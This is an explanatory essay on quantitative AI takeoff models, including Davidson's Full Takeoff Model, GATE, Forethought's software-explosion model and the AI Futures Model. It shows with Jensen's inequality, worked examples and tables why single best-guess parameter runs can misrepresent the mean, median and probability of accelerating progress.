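# Why best-guess parameters mislead in nonlinear AI takeoff models

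## What takeoff models compute and what a best-guess run is

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations that simulates how fast AI improves as AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching people at some or all of that research to far exceeding them. Forecasters build these models to estimate when takeoff might begin and how long it might last.

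The idea is older than the models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". By late 2026 a weaker form of this process was under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

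### The feedback loop and the growth equation

Better AI does more research, which yields better AI. But people find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort, and this works against the loop.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two forces in a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency needs six papers and the one after that needs 18. Two systems take three months to write the six papers, and four systems take four and a half months to write the 18. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Now suppose the number of papers needed grows by only 50% each time, from two to three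 to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and an endless series of them would take eight months in total. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Most takeoff models put the same contest into one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 for technology in general, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it applies to AI. With S for software, it reads:

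dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, or how much useful work AI systems can do on a given amount of hardware, and dS/dt is the speed at which S rises. L is the research labour spent improving it. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

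While people do the research, L comes from outside the equation. The loop closes when AI supplies the labour. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × S. Substituting this and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = δ × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the exponent λ−β determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

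The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research, or r, matters most in what follows. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Such acceleration with no additional hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

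Ignoring duplication, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This ratio is about 1.35 at r = 0.7, so doublings slow down, and about 0.63 at r = 3, so they speed up. Duplication moves both ratios towards 1 because it reduces the speed gained from a larger workforce.

Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on S once the loop has closed, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. The threshold between slowing and accelerating is exactly 1 under both definitions, but the values otherwise differ. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05.

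When r is above 1, S in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers use the equation for the period before some limit takes hold, and several build a limit into their models.

### Four models

Tom Davidson described the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the software. The user's inputs include the compute that full automation would have required with 2020 algorithms, the gap in effective compute between the 20 percent and 100 percent marks, the growth of investment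 and the diminishing returns to research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three linked production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model uses them to calculate yearly paths for software, hardware, training budgets and the size of the economy.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model. Such models join a physical or technical system, most often the climate, to the economy. In GATE, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The user sets parameters such as how well AI can substitute for human labour and how much effective compute full automation needs, and the model computes growth, investment and the share of tasks that AI performs.

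Davidson and Houlden's model is much smaller. They built it for the research group Forethought and described it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when AI can do all AI research, holds computing power constant and tracks only software progress. Its four inputs are the initial jump in the speed of progress, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, the strength of the duplication effect, and r. The model calculates how many years of progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year.

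The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as separate abilities that AI automates at different times. It outputs dates for milestones, including the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete.

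The AI Futures Model has changed several times since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecasters' estimates after three months of new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how far off full coding automation is. It also began to simulate the time it takes to train a new AI system, since a software improvement has no effect until a new system is trained. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the equations and parameter distributions but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress.

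METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces them to eight and shows how the loop works before AI can do everything. When AI has taken over a fraction f of research tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so the human labour on each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1−f). It doubles when AI does half the tasks and rises a hundredfold when AI does 99 percent. In METR's version f never reaches 1, and the model covers the run-up to full automation but not the takeoff after it.

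### Measured inputs and guessed inputs

The evidence for these inputs is very uneven. Among the important ones, r has perhaps the best data. Eth and Davidson take their main figure from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard fell steadily between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers who published on both computer vision and deep learning as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. Central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

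Even this input requires a good deal of judgement before a model can use it. Forethought starts from the measured value of 1.4 and makes five adjustments. Two raise r to about 4, because better training also makes AI more capable and techniques applied after training add further gains. The other three lower it to 1.2, to account for the lack of growth in computing power, the loss of new hardware scales to explore, and returns that worsen over time. The final estimate is close to the measured value only by coincidence, because the large corrections nearly cancel.

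Other inputs come from asking people for estimates. For the initial jump in speed, Forethought draws on a survey of five researchers, whose answers averaged 5 times the recent pace of AI progress when they were asked directly and 14 times when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. (Both are geometric means, which suit quantities that multiply.) The AI Futures Model needs a figure for how much AI already speeds up programmers, and the available estimates differ. Lifland and colleagues, writing in August, cite a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

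Nobody can measure some of the inputs yet. To estimate how far software can still improve, Forethought compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, then lists ways a learner might beat the brain. The listed gains came to as much as 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the brain. Forethought considered that figure extremely high, suspected some double counting, and lowered it to 10. Davidson's best guess for the gap in effective compute between 20 percent and full automation is four orders of magnitude, but Davidson finds anything from one to eight plausible, a ten-million-fold range. METR describes its own parameter values as "basically educated guesses". A best guess in a model's documentation is therefore often just the middle of a very wide interval.

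### The central run and propagation

A central run is one run of a model with every parameter at its best guess, usually its median. Take the Forethought model as an example. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so at the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. The program doubles the software, moves the clock forward by 11 days and calculates how long the next doubling will take. With the median r of 1.2, and with Forethought's allowance for duplication and for research that also needs computing power, the next doubling takes about 3 percent less time. The program then lowers r slightly, by an amount chosen so that r reaches zero when software hits its limit, and repeats the cycle. The output is one curve of software against time.

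A "best guess" can be either the median or the mean of a distribution. Forethought's distribution for the initial speed-up runs from 2 to 32 and gives every doubling the same probability, so its median is 8 but its mean is about 11. Two careful people with the same beliefs could therefore use different values in their best-guess runs.

Propagation, also called the Monte Carlo method, means running the model many times on parameter values drawn from probability distributions to produce a distribution of outcomes. A draw is one set of sampled values and the run it produces. Forethought samples its four parameters this way, and METR samples its eight. Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model both this way and at best-guess values.

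*GATE* has an optional "uncertainty" setting that simulates investors who do not know how much compute automation will require, learn as they go, and may spend less in the meantime. This changes the investors' behaviour within a single run. It does not propagate the user's own uncertainty about the inputs, which still requires running the model with different values.

The middle of a distribution of outcomes can mean the mode (the most likely outcome), the median (the outcome that half the draws fall below and half above), or the mean (the average over all draws). A central run gives the outcome at median parameters, which need not equal any of the three.

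Suppose, as an invented example, that takeoff has two stages, and each independently has a 35 percent chance of taking 2 months, a 35 percent chance of taking 3 months and a 30 percent chance of taking 10 months. The median for each stage is 3 months, so the central run, which uses the medians, takes 6 months. But the most likely total is 5 months, the mean is 9.5 and the median is 12. The median total is so high because one 10-month stage is enough to delay the whole takeoff. Each stage has a 70 percent chance of avoiding that delay, but the chance that both avoid it, as they do in the central run, is only 49 percent.

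Readers have confused these quantities in practice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fast takeoff scenario in detail, and many people took the year in the title for the authors' central forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

If AI never reaches full automation in a draw, that draw has no takeoff length, so a mean over all draws does not exist. Davidson handles this by reporting takeoff speeds only for draws that reach full automation by 2100. A central run hides the problem because it is a single run, which either reaches full automation or does not.

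Central runs are still popular for sensible reasons. They are quick to compute. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a web page where a visitor enters parameters for Davidson's model and sees the results, a format that suits one run far better than thousands. A central run can also be plotted as a single curve, so a reader can see progress bend upwards or flatten out. Many draws plotted together are harder to read, and their average may follow a path that no single draw takes.

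The greatest attraction of a best-guess run is probably that someone can explain each step. Davidson builds up the best-guess answer in stages, starting with human investment alone, then adding bottlenecks, then adding the help that AI gives to research. The report gives the number of years that each change adds or removes, so a critic can point to the stage they dispute. This is very useful in a model with 33 parameters, and METR says it built a smaller model partly because complex ones are hard to understand.

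The central run is therefore a good tool for understanding a model, but a forecast has to reflect how uncertain the inputs are, and the central run uses only their middle values. Propagating that uncertainty may change little in some models, but in others the central run may show a date, a speed or even a direction of progress inconsistent with most draws. Anyone who runs a takeoff model, or has to act on one, needs to know when the central run can stand for the distribution of results.

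## Testing whether a central run can stand for the distribution

A central run can match either the mean or the median of a set of outcomes exactly and still miss the other by years. Its gap from the mean depends on the curvature of the model, as Jensen's inequality describes, while its gap from the median depends on how many draws fall on each side of it.

### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the theorem in 1906. Write X for an uncertain input, f for the function that turns the input into an outcome, and E for the mean over all draws. If the graph of f curves upwards (a convex function), then:

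E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

The left side of the inequality is the average outcome of many draws, and the right side is the outcome of a single run at the average input. If the graph curves downwards (a concave function), the inequality reverses. The difference between the two sides is called the Jensen gap. Liao and Berg (2017) point out in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* that the gap disappears only if the input does not vary or the function is a straight line.

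Biologists call ignoring this gap the "fallacy of the average". *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) illustrates it with an animal whose body is at 21°C all night and 31°C all day. Its average temperature is 26°C, but its average metabolic rate is lower than it would be at a constant 26°C, because the curve relating metabolism to temperature bends downwards over that range. Near the lowest temperature the animal can survive, the curve bends upwards, and the same fluctuation raises the average metabolic rate. The direction of the error therefore depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover.

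### One uncertain growth rate

Suppose AI software grows at a continuous rate of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 a year, with equal probability. At a rate g, it grows by a factor of e^(g×t) in t years.

| Growth rate per year | Rise after three years | Wait for a 20-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 6 years |
| 1 (central run) | 20-fold | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 90-fold | 2 years |
| Mean of the three draws | 38-fold | 3.67 years |

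The mean rise is nearly twice the central one because the fast draw ends 70 above the central run and the slow draw only 16 below it. The slow draw has the larger effect on the wait, lengthening it by three years, while the fast draw shortens it by one.

So the same uncertainty raises expected progress and lengthens the expected wait. Both happen because the first calculation averages levels at a fixed date, the second averages dates at a fixed level, and both curves bend upwards. The two calculations are easy to mix up. If a forecaster plots the average of the three growth paths, it crosses 20-fold at about 2.5 years, which is earlier than the central run even though the average wait is longer. This happens because the fast path pulls the average up while the slow path is still far below 20-fold.

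The result for waiting times holds well beyond this example. Ord calculates the time to reach a given level of AI by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is inversely proportional to the speed of progress at that point. If all those speeds are multiplied by the same uncertain factor, the total wait is proportional to one over that factor, which is a convex function for positive values. A run at the mean speed therefore always gives a shorter wait than the mean over draws.

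Expected progress by a fixed date is less predictable, because several takeoff models include a ceiling on how good software can get. If the example above had a hard ceiling at 30-fold, the fast draw would stop at 30 instead of 90, the other two would not change, and the mean rise would fall from 38-fold to 18-fold, below the central run. The curve would still bend upwards at first but flatten at the ceiling, and the flattening would outweigh the upward bend. The waits for a 20-fold rise would not change.

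Jensen's inequality compares the mean outcome with the outcome of a run at the mean input, but most central runs use median inputs. The mean and median are equal in the example because the growth rates are symmetric. If the rates were 0.5, 1 and 2, the median would still be 1 but the mean would be 1.17. The mean wait would be 3.5 years, compared with 3 years for a run at the median rate and about 2.6 for a run at the mean rate. Both runs would underestimate the mean wait, but the median run would be closer. For progress by a fixed date, the median run would underestimate the mean by more than the run at the mean rate.

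### Estimating the size of the gap

A short formula gives the approximate size of the gap:

E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) ≈ ½ × f″(E[X]) × variance of X

Here f″ is the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the curve bends at the mean input. The gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the spread. In the growth example, the curvature of the three-year rise is about 181 and the variance of the growth rate is 1/6, so the formula gives a gap of 15, compared with a true gap of 18.

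The approximation treats the curvature as constant, so it works best when the inputs stay close to the mean. The next table keeps the middle growth rate at 1 and varies how far the other two are from it.

| Growth rates | Mean rise: exact | Mean rise: formula | Mean wait: exact | Mean wait: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1, 1.1 | 20.7-fold | 20.7-fold | 3.02 years | 3.02 years |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 38.2-fold | 35.1-fold | 3.67 years | 3.50 years |
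| 0.1, 1, 1.9 | 107-fold | 69-fold | 11.5 years | 4.6 years |

The formula is almost exact for the narrow spread, and a central run would have been nearly as accurate. For the widest spread, the formula gives less than half of the expected wait, even though that spread is still modest compared with the uncertainty in some takeoff inputs.

*Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) describes two situations in which a single variance term is not enough. In the first, the curvature changes by orders of magnitude over the range of the input, as it does for exponentials and logarithms. In the growth example, the curvature is 20 times greater at a rate of 1.5 than at 0.5. In the second, the input has a long tail on one side, as in log-normal and Pareto distributions. Takeoff models often combine the two, because they contain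 exponential growth and their inputs could be several times too high or too low. When the tail is on the high side and the curvature increases towards it, the formula consistently gives too low a mean.

Mishra also proves that the formula's error is at most one sixth of the largest third derivative in the range, multiplied by the average cubed distance from the mean. For growth rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, this bound is 0.08 and the estimated gap is 0.60, so the estimate is trustworthy. For rates of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the bound is 34 and the estimated gap is 15. The actual error is only 3, but the bound alone is too loose to show this.

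Adding more terms to the formula improves the estimate, but not always enough. Mishra's longer version, which includes the skewness of the input and the weight of its tails, raises the estimated mean in the middle row of the table from 35.1 to 38.0, very close to the exact value. In the bottom row, it raises the estimated wait only from 4.6 to 5.9 years, still about half the true figure.

Most takeoff models are computer programs that can't be differentiated by hand, but three runs are enough for a rough estimate of the gap. One run uses the mean of the uncertain input, and the other two use values one standard deviation below and above it. The gap is approximately the average of the outer two results minus the central result. In the growth example, the outer runs give rises of 5.9-fold and 68-fold, which average 37-fold. Subtracting the central 20 leaves 17, close to the true gap of 18.

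If the estimated gap is large, averaging many random draws is better than using the approximation. Denny also recommends this, and considers more than about 30 draws sufficient whatever the shape of the distribution. That is optimistic for takeoff models. Even with the three growth rates above, the average of 30 draws would typically be off by about 7 when the true mean is 38.

### Why medians behave differently

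In the growth example, the central run matches both medians but neither mean. The rises are 4.5, 20 and 90, and the central run's is 20. The waits are 2, 3 and 6 years, and the central run's is 3.

When a model has one uncertain parameter and the outcome only rises, or only falls, as that parameter increases, a central run at the parameter's median gives the median outcome, however sharply the curve bends. Half of the draws have parameter values below the median. Their outcomes are below the central run's if the outcome rises with the parameter and above it if the outcome falls, so half the draws lie on each side in both cases. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) calls this the invariance property of the median and contrasts it with the mean, which has this property only if the function is a straight line.

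The same argument applies to other percentiles. If progress rises with the growth rate, a run at the 10th percentile of the growth rate gives the 10th percentile of progress. The same run gives the 90th percentile of the wait, because faster growth shortens the wait. When only one parameter is uncertain, a few runs can therefore trace the whole distribution.

Textbooks sometimes state the rule too loosely. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) shows that it can fail even for a function that always rises, if the function jumps. Under the usual definition of a percentile, the rule holds for functions that never fall and are continuous from the left, meaning that the value at a jump belongs to the lower piece. In practice this matters when the median input lies exactly on a jump. If a modeller sets a parameter to the value at which the program switches equations, the central run gives the result on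 one side of the jump, and a tiny change in the input could give the result on the other.

A more common problem is an outcome that rises and then falls as a parameter increases. Suppose a company divides its computing power between experiments and training, and progress is proportional to x × (1 − x), where x is the share for experiments. Progress is zero if either activity gets nothing. A forecaster treats every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The central run, at x = 0.5, gives 0.25, which is the best case in the whole distribution. The median over all draws is about 0.19.

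### Several uncertain parameters

Takeoff models usually have more than one uncertain parameter, and the median rule does not hold in general for such models, because the draw with the median outcome need not have the median value of each parameter. In the two-stage example in the previous section, the median takeoff lasted twice as long as the central run.

A run with every parameter at its median can land far from the median outcome. Suppose two independent stages of takeoff each last 1, 2 or 10 years, with equal probability. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the central run takes 4 years. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, with a median of 11 and a mean of 8.67. No combination takes between 4 and 11 years, so the mean is not a possible outcome. The central run gives the longest takeoff in which neither stage lasts 10 years.

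Dividing takeoff into more stages can easily make the central run less representative, even when each stage has a reasonable best guess, because each extra stage is another opportunity for a long delay. The chance that takeoff takes no longer than in the central run is 44 percent with two stages, 30 percent with three and 13 percent with five. With five stages, the central run gives 10 years, but the median is 23. These figures assume that the stages are independent, and links between them would change the result.

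Cost estimators ran into this problem decades ago. *How to Make Your Point Estimate Look Like a Cost-Risk Analysis* (Book, 2004) describes how, until well into the 1990s, estimators of space systems and other advanced technology added up the most likely cost of each component and often wrongly presented the sum as the most likely cost of the programme. The chance of completing the programme for that amount was typically between 20 and 30 percent. Giguet and Morlat had explained the error for public works in 1952.

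Book's estimators added modes rather than medians. When costs have a long upper tail, the mode usually lies below the median, so a central run at medians should do somewhat better than theirs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, gives a milder example in *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*. A programme with a point estimate of $825,000 has about a 40 percent chance of costing that much or less. The median of the simulated costs is $908,000, and a manager who wanted a 70 percent chance of staying within budget would need $1,096,000. GAO adds that the mean is usually higher than the median, since large overruns are more likely than large underruns. These percentages do not carry over directly to takeoff models, which do more than add up stages. But the stages of a takeoff do add up in the same way, and delays have a long upper tail for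 much the same reasons.

A central run sometimes matches the median even when several parameters are uncertain. If independent inputs add up and each has a symmetric distribution, the total is symmetric too, and the central run gives its exact median. If the inputs multiply, the central run gives the exact median when each is symmetric in ratio terms, so that half the best guess is as likely as double, as in a log-normal distribution. A central run can therefore be a good guide to the median of a model that multiplies a few such factors, even if the factors are very uncertain and the mean is far from the median.

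### A published formula with three inputs

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's recent models makes it possible to check all this by hand. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The November 2026 update has since overtaken that forecast, since all of its forecasters now expect the more demanding SAR milestone in 2027. The formula is still a convenient example:

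time = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. In the model, the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. The logarithm is the number of times this extra speed must double to reach the level of an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

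The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling about every 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest AI system in the surveys was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

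Changing only the present uplift has a large and lopsided effect:

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Time to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower figure from METR's study | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | Upper figure from METR's study | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | 13 months |

The values 1.04 and 4 are both about a factor of two away from 2, but 1.04 lengthens the forecast by 23 months, while 4 shortens it by only 8. This is because the forecast depends on the extra speed, which is the value minus 1. Going from 2 to 4 triples the extra speed, from 1 to 3, while going from 2 to 1.04 divides it by 25. If AI is barely helping programmers today, a small error in measuring that help changes the forecast by many months.

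The target uplift matters much less. The full AI Futures Model has a median uplift of 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, and using 32 instead of 20 adds only 3.5 months to the wait. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so uncertainty about the doubling time alone creates no Jensen gap. If the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5, the wait is 15 months.

If present uplifts of 1.04, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the mean wait is 26 months. The median is the central run's 21 months, because the wait always gets shorter as the present uplift rises. Equal weights exaggerate the uncertainty, since Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as close to a lower bound. If the doubling time is also uncertain, with 3.5, 5 and 7 months equally likely and independent of the uplift, the nine combinations give waits of 9 to 62 months. The mean rises to 27 months, but the median is still 21.

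The central run stays near the middle of the distribution here, unlike in the two-stage example, because this formula multiplies its two uncertain quantities and each is roughly symmetric in ratio terms. For instance, the number of doublings can be about twice the central value or about 0.6 times it. In the two-stage example, a stage that might last 1, 2 or 10 years can be one year shorter than its central value or eight years longer, and nothing offsets the delay.

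Even a correct median doesn't show a distribution's spread or skew. In August, Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder, which adjusted for factors missing from the models, had a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. With a tail that long, the mean must be years later than the median.

### When a central run is safe

Sometimes a central run is close enough. One of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations in the November update gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in its parameters. The following checks help show whether a central run is close enough for a given model, and most need only a few extra runs.

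1. Decide whether the forecast needs a mean or a median. For a mean, the central run is safe only if the outcome is close to a straight line in each uncertain parameter over its whole plausible range, or if the ranges are very narrow. The run should then use mean inputs, and any parameters that multiply each other should be independent.

2. Vary one parameter at a time. Run the model at its 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, with everything else at the median. If the outcome rises and then falls, or the reverse, the central run may be far from the median even with a single uncertain parameter.

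3. Count the parameters that make a real difference. If only one does, and the outcome moves in one direction as it increases, a central run at median inputs gives a reliable median.

4. If several matter, compare how far each moves the outcome at its 10th and 90th percentiles. The central run is likely to be near the median if the two effects are about equal in size. For stages that add up, compare years gained and lost. For factors that multiply, compare ratios. One parameter with a much larger effect on one side is a reason to run the full simulation, and so are several with smaller imbalances in the same direction.

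5. Look for places where the outcome becomes very steep. A growth rate near zero and a present uplift near 1 both produce enormous waits, and the mean wait may even be infinite.

6. Change pairs of important parameters together. Varying them one at a time misses any case where two moderately bad values are much worse in combination. If the joint effect is far from what the separate effects suggest, only propagation will give a dependable answer.

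7. Check whether any plausible input changes the kind of outcome as well as its size. If some draws accelerate while others fizzle, or some never reach the milestone at all, the forecast needs the probability of each, which a central run cannot give.

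## Checking whether the parameters straddle the line between slowing and accelerating progress

A central run uses a single value of r, so it shows only what happens on one side of the line at r = 1. In effect, this amounts to assuming that the probability of acceleration is either 0 or 100 percent, even if the best guess for r is very close to 1.

Suppose a forecaster thinks r could be up to three times higher or lower than the best guess, with every doubling in that range equally likely. With a best guess of 0.95, progress slows in the central run but accelerates in 48 percent of draws. Raising the best guess to 1.05 makes progress accelerate in the central run and in 52 percent of draws. A small piece of evidence can therefore reverse the central run while changing the probability of acceleration by less than five percentage points.

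### Forethought's equations

Forethought's model repeats two steps each time software doubles:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from start to ceiling)

At r = 1 the exponent in the first step is zero, so every doubling takes as long as the last. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel research labour suddenly doubles. It affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

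The second step lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, so r has halved when software is halfway to its ceiling, counted in doublings. Forethought admits that this could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might hold up until software is very near its limits or collapse long before then.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
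| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so every doubling within the range is equally likely. For the ceiling, every order of magnitude is equally likely.

The share of draws with r above 1 follows directly from its range. It is the distance from 1 to 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, divided by the distance from 0.4 to 3.6:

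ln(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.28 ÷ 2.20 = 58 percent

So 58 percent of draws begin by accelerating and 42 percent begin by slowing down. The central run, at 1.2, accelerates.

### Runs on each side of the line

To convert doublings into years of progress, Forethought assumes that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress. With software doubling every three months, a year of AI progress at recent rates equals eight software doublings. Forethought also equates each order of magnitude below the ceiling with one such year. Together, these assumptions put the median ceiling 88 doublings away. The runs below use them and keep every input except r at its median.

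If r starts at 1.2, each doubling lowers it by about 0.014, so it drops below 1 after 15 doublings, a little under five months in. By then the doubling time has fallen from 11.4 days to 8.6. It then rises to about 17 days by the end of the year.

At r = 0.8, the first doubling also takes 11.4 days, but the second takes 12.0 and the third 12.7. The slowdown gets steeper because r keeps falling, and by the end of the year a doubling takes about 44 days. So software progress can slow from the first day of a takeoff and still, a year later, be twice as fast as it was before full automation.

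| Starting r | Second doubling compared with the first | Progress in the first year, in years at recent rates | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 13% longer | 1.6 | 8.7 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 2.1 | 27 months |
| 1.2 (central run) | 3% shorter | 4.4 | 7 months |
| 1.9 | 9% shorter | 9.3 | 4 months |

The value 0.63 is the median of the draws below the line, and 1.9 is the median of those above it, so those two rows show a typical run of each kind. The central run differs from both, making nearly three times as much progress in its first year as the typical slowing run and less than half as much as the typical accelerating one.

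Its acceleration is also weak. The pace of progress peaks only a third above its starting value before the approaching ceiling slows it. The pace doubles at some point only if r starts above about 1.35, which happens in about 45 percent of draws if the other inputs stay at their medians. "Progress accelerates" can describe anything from a slight speedup lasting a few weeks to a long explosion, so a forecast should state how much acceleration counts.

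An estimate of r should also specify the stage of automation it applies to. One variant of Forethought's model begins before full automation, when software has more room to improve and returns are higher. Its median r is 1.7, with the same factor of three on either side, so 74 percent of draws start above 1. By the time AI does all the research in that variant, r will have fallen. The 74 percent and 58 percent figures therefore describe different stages and should not be treated as rival estimates of one quantity.

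### The line that the question draws

In Forethought's full simulation, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57 percent of draws, and at least ten years of progress did in 18 percent. Forethought rounds these to 60 and 20 percent and advises taking no more than one significant figure seriously. In 41 percent of draws, the three years of progress took four months or less.

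The 57 percent is close to the 58 percent of draws with r above 1, but they are different sets of draws. Making three years of progress in one requires 24 doublings, and whether a run completes them in time depends heavily on the initial speed-up, because doubling it halves the time each doubling takes. A run needs an initial speed-up of about 5 if r is 1.2 and about 18 if r is 0.8, and 18 is well within Forethought's range. If only the speed-up varies, about 68 percent of runs at r = 1.2 make three years of progress in one, and so do 21 percent of runs at r = 0.8.

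Which threshold matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether governments would have time to respond probably cares more about how much progress happens in a year than about whether it accelerates during that year. Changing the inputs can also affect the chance of crossing one threshold much more than another. The variant that starts before full automation uses more generous inputs than the standard version, which raised the chance of ten years of progress in one from 17 to 32 percent, but the chance of three years of progress in one only from 56 to 59 percent.

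### A second model with the opposite central answer

The AI Futures Model, as released in December 2025, has a threshold of its own. It measures progress by AI's uplift to software research as a whole, and the test is whether each doubling of uplift comes faster than the last through better research taste alone. The formula has the same form as Forethought's:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

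Here m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so the central run has no explosion. Yet 38 percent of the simulations had one, and in 17 percent each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before.

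Forethought's distribution gives a 58 percent chance of an explosion and the AI Futures Model's gives 38 percent, so neither probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. The central runs alone make the disagreement look much larger, because Forethought's has an explosion and the AI Futures Model's does not.

Part of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Forethought counts everything AI labour contributes to software, while the AI Futures Model's test leaves out improvements in coding, growth in computing power and the ceiling on intelligence. A draw can fail the test and still have a fast takeoff because computing power grows during the takeoff. Fast takeoffs are also more common in draws where automation comes early, so the 38 percent figure is an average over quite different futures.

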